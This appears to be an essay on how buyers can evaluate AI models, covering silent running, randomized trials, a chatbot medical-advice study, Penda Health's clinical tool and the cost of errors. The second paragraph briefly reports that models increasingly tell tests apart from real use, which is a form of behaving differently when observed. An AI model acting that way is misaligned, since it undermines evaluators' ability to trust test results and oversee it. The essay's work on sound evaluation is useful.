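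In a silent run, the model receives each new case while staff work as usual without seeing its answers. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. On earlier data it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it gave an infant with a blockage a higher score than one without in 90% of pairs. On new patients the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of data from silent runs.

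*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent running because past data may lack the mix of cases and the working conditions that a model will meet. Bengio and colleagues report a newer problem, which is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Silent running helps with this too, because the model gets the same input as it would in real use and so has fewer clues that it is being tested.

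However, nobody sees the model's answers during silent running, so this method can't directly show that the model saves work or time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. Testing that requires a randomized trial, in which chance decides who works with which model. The groups are then similar on average in every other way, so a clear difference in results is very probably due to the model.

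METR randomized individual tasks in its trial with software developers. That works less well when people learn from the tool, because they carry what they learned into the tasks without it. Randomizing people is better in such cases.

Randomized trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends first learning as much as possible from existing data and silent runs. A buyer with ten candidates could test them all on past cases, run the best three silently, and then hold a trial comparing only the best two with the current process.

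### Chatbots and medical advice

A trial led by the University of Oxford shows why a comparison needs several parts. It tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, including one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends.

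In one study, researchers first gave medical scenarios directly to the language models GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. They then randomly assigned nearly 1,300 people to use either one of these models or any other method they chose, usually a search engine. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose the next step, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant lead over the chatbot users.

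Both comparisons were necessary. The 95% result shows that the models' medical knowledge was not the main problem. The control group shows that chatbots did not help. The 35% result alone could not have shown this, because people without a chatbot might have done even worse.

The researchers also compared these results with the models' results on exam questions and with simulated patients, and neither predicted how badly people would do. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that models that did well on standard tests faltered when they dealt with people. Participants often did not know what information the chatbot needed and struggled to separate good advice from bad. Some ignored a correct diagnosis.

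Small differences in wording also changed GPT-4o's advice. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, one participant described suddenly having the worst headache ever and was correctly advised to get help immediately. Another wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine.

A simulated patient who states every symptom clearly in the first message would not reveal these problems. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* still recommends simulated users because they are quick and cheap, but only after testers have checked them against data from real users.

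The exact percentages may not apply to real patients today. The study used only ten written cases, which participants acted out, and its models date from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone could have raised the 95% by at most 5 points.

A study of a larger set of models found a similar gap between the work models do alone and the work people do with them. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts to work with one of 13 models or without AI. Experts graded their work on a seven-point scale, and it averaged 3.9 with AI and 3.3 without. When the models did the tasks alone, those trained with more computing power produced better work. When people used them, quality stayed the same from one generation of models to the next, though each year of progress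 cut the time per task by about 8%.

A buyer who ranked these models by what the models produced on their own would have expected better reports from the newer ones, but would have got equally good reports sooner. Merali thinks people stop improving a piece of work once it seems good enough. Participants could use the models only through a text chat, so the newest ones may have been able to do more than the experiment allowed.

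### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, helps clinicians by using GPT-4o to check their notes as they write. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool or the study, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a first month for getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the panel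 and took part in the analysis.

The study combined a randomized trial with silent running, in which AI Consult also checked the notes of clinicians who did not have the tool, but did not show them the results. This let the researchers compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups did, so the clinicians with the tool were mostly not acting on its warnings.

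During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. If Penda had only run the tool without showing clinicians its warnings, it could have learned that the warnings were good but not that clinicians would ignore them.

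The study's main weakness is how it measured errors. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could seem to prevent errors without changing the care. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was also low, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

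A later trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm. The patients, the people who phoned them and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know who had used the tool.

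Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not show that the tool prevented treatment failures. Doctors again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

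The two studies are compatible. Better notes and plans may prevent few treatment failures within two weeks if most patients would recover anyway. The clinicians in the later trial also had no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases. Buyers have good evidence that AI Consult improves records, but not yet that it reduces treatment failures.

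Neither study compared competing models. To do that, Penda would have to randomly assign clinicians to model A, model B or no tool. The difference between two good models would probably be smaller than that between a good model and none, so the trial would need more patients.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose one model succeeds on 73% of tasks and another on 70%. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of tasks needed per model is about

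*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4071 / 0.0009, or about 3,500 tasks per model. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

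The test can be much smaller if both models do the same tasks, because tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. The number of shared tasks needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in success rates and *q* is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds. Suppose only the first model succeeds on 6.5% of tasks and only the second on 3.5%. Then *q* is 10%, *d* is 3%, and about 860 tasks are enough.

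The reduction in the number of tasks depends on how alike the models are. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 41% of tasks, and the second formula would also give 3,500. The testers would still need to collect only one set of tasks instead of two.

Testers can give competing models the same tasks when they replay past cases or run the models without showing clinicians the output, but usually not in a randomized trial. A clinician can't treat the same patient twice, once with each model, so a trial needs more patients.

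Both formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, as do invoices from the same supplier, so each additional patient or invoice adds less information than an independent one would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by making their trial 50% larger. The same increase would raise the number of shared tasks from 860 to about 1,300.

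Measuring rare outcomes takes far larger samples. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000. Testers must therefore choose between a frequent outcome that matters less and a rare one they can't measure well.

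### What an error costs

A statistically clear difference may still be too small to matter, and a model with fewer errors may cost more to use. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, combine these considerations by expressing them all in dollars:

cost per task = *C* + *λ*ₗ*L* + *λ*ₑ*E* + *λ*ₐ*A*

Here *C* is the model's fee, *L* is the time it takes, *E* is its error rate and *A* is the share of tasks it declines. Each *λ* is the amount the buyer would pay to avoid one second of waiting, one error or one unanswered task.

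Suppose the company with the invoices has 10,000 of them. Model A answers every one and gets 3% wrong. Model B gets 2% wrong and passes another 10% to a person, whose time costs $2 per invoice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 300 | 200 |
| Invoices passed to a person | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the person's time | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total if an error costs $50 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
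| Total if an error costs $5 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

B avoids 100 errors for $2,000, so it is the better choice if an error costs more than $20. An accuracy ranking would put B first even if an error cost less than that. The models' fees would hardly affect the result, because 10,000 tasks cost between $1 and $62 at the prices Artificial Analysis gives for Drex Max and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The example assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If the person got 2% of the 1,000 invoices wrong, B would cost another $1,000 at $50 per error and would still be cheaper. A bigger problem is that some errors cost far more than others. Most wrong invoices might take a few minutes to correct, while one large payment to a fraudster could cost more than all the others together. So the company should record what each error would have cost instead of only counting errors.

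These costs can be hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson try to estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts and the chance of a lawsuit. They calculate $333 but give about $1,000 elsewhere in the same passage, and both figures leave out the harm to patients who never sue. They sensibly recommend working out which model is best across a range of possible error costs. The invoice company, for example, needs to know only whether a typical error costs it more or less than $20.

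The cost of waiting can matter too. On hard mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that models that reason at length were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent. When they priced waiting time at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per error.

### Objections and replies

A careful comparison may cost more than it saves. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* replies that testers should weigh its cost against the harm it could prevent. That answers the objection only if the test could change the buyer's decision. In the invoice example, suppose exactly one of models A and B is wrong on 3% of invoices. The formula for shared tasks then gives a sample of about 2,340 invoices. Establishing the right answer for each costs $2, so the test costs about $4,700. If an error costs $50 and the test leads the company to choose B instead of A, the test saves $3,000 per 10,000 invoices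 and pays for itself after about 16,000. A firm with a few hundred invoices a year would do better to choose from published results.

Delay is a more serious problem in a field that moves this fast. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time GPT-4o was an old model. But much of this delay comes from follow-up, analysis and publication, and a company testing for its own use can skip publication. It can also run the trial while introducing the tool, as Penda did in the first study. If it can't train all its staff at once, it could draw lots to decide who gets the tool first and compare them with those still waiting.

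Testing on real work can expose private information, especially if a buyer sends the same records to several competing companies. Testers can reduce this risk by removing personal details first. Penda told its clinicians not to put names or numbers in their notes, and its data team then found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes and blacked them out. Silent running makes approval easier because it does not affect anyone's care. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, British hospitals could approve a silent test on anonymised data as a routine service evaluation. If even anonymised records are too sensitive to share, a buyer can test downloadable models on its own computers, though this leaves out models offered only online.

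Results also go out of date, and Agweyu and colleagues describe theirs as a snapshot of one version of the model. A buyer can retest with less work by keeping the harness, the grading rules and the analysis, and drawing a fresh sample of tasks each time. The buyer can then run a new model alongside the current one, without using its output, before switching. The buyer should also retest when the work changes, for example when a large supplier adopts a new invoice format, because a model can fail on new cases even if it stays the same, as the kidney model did on new patients.

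Findings about how people use a model may remain true after its scores are out of date. Clinicians who ignore one model's warnings may well ignore the next one's, and people who leave out important symptoms will probably still do so with a better chatbot. Retesting should show whether these problems persist with a new model.

Finally, a result from one workplace may not hold in another. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 translators. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the quality of their work by 0.18 standard deviations. They also worked 12% faster, and less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. The later experiment with managers, consultants and analysts showed no such improvement in quality. Someone who hires experienced consultants could therefore learn little about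 quality from the experiment with translators.

Before relying on a published trial, a buyer can run a small local check, much as users of decision models correct the probabilities with a few hundred examples of their own. Penda's clinics are private, urban and regularly audited, so the results may differ in a rural public clinic. That clinic might benefit more from AI Consult if its clinicians make more errors, or less if it lacks the recommended tests and drugs. It could run the tool for a few weeks without showing clinicians the warnings, and have a doctor review the red ones to see how many were correct and how many its staff could have acted on.
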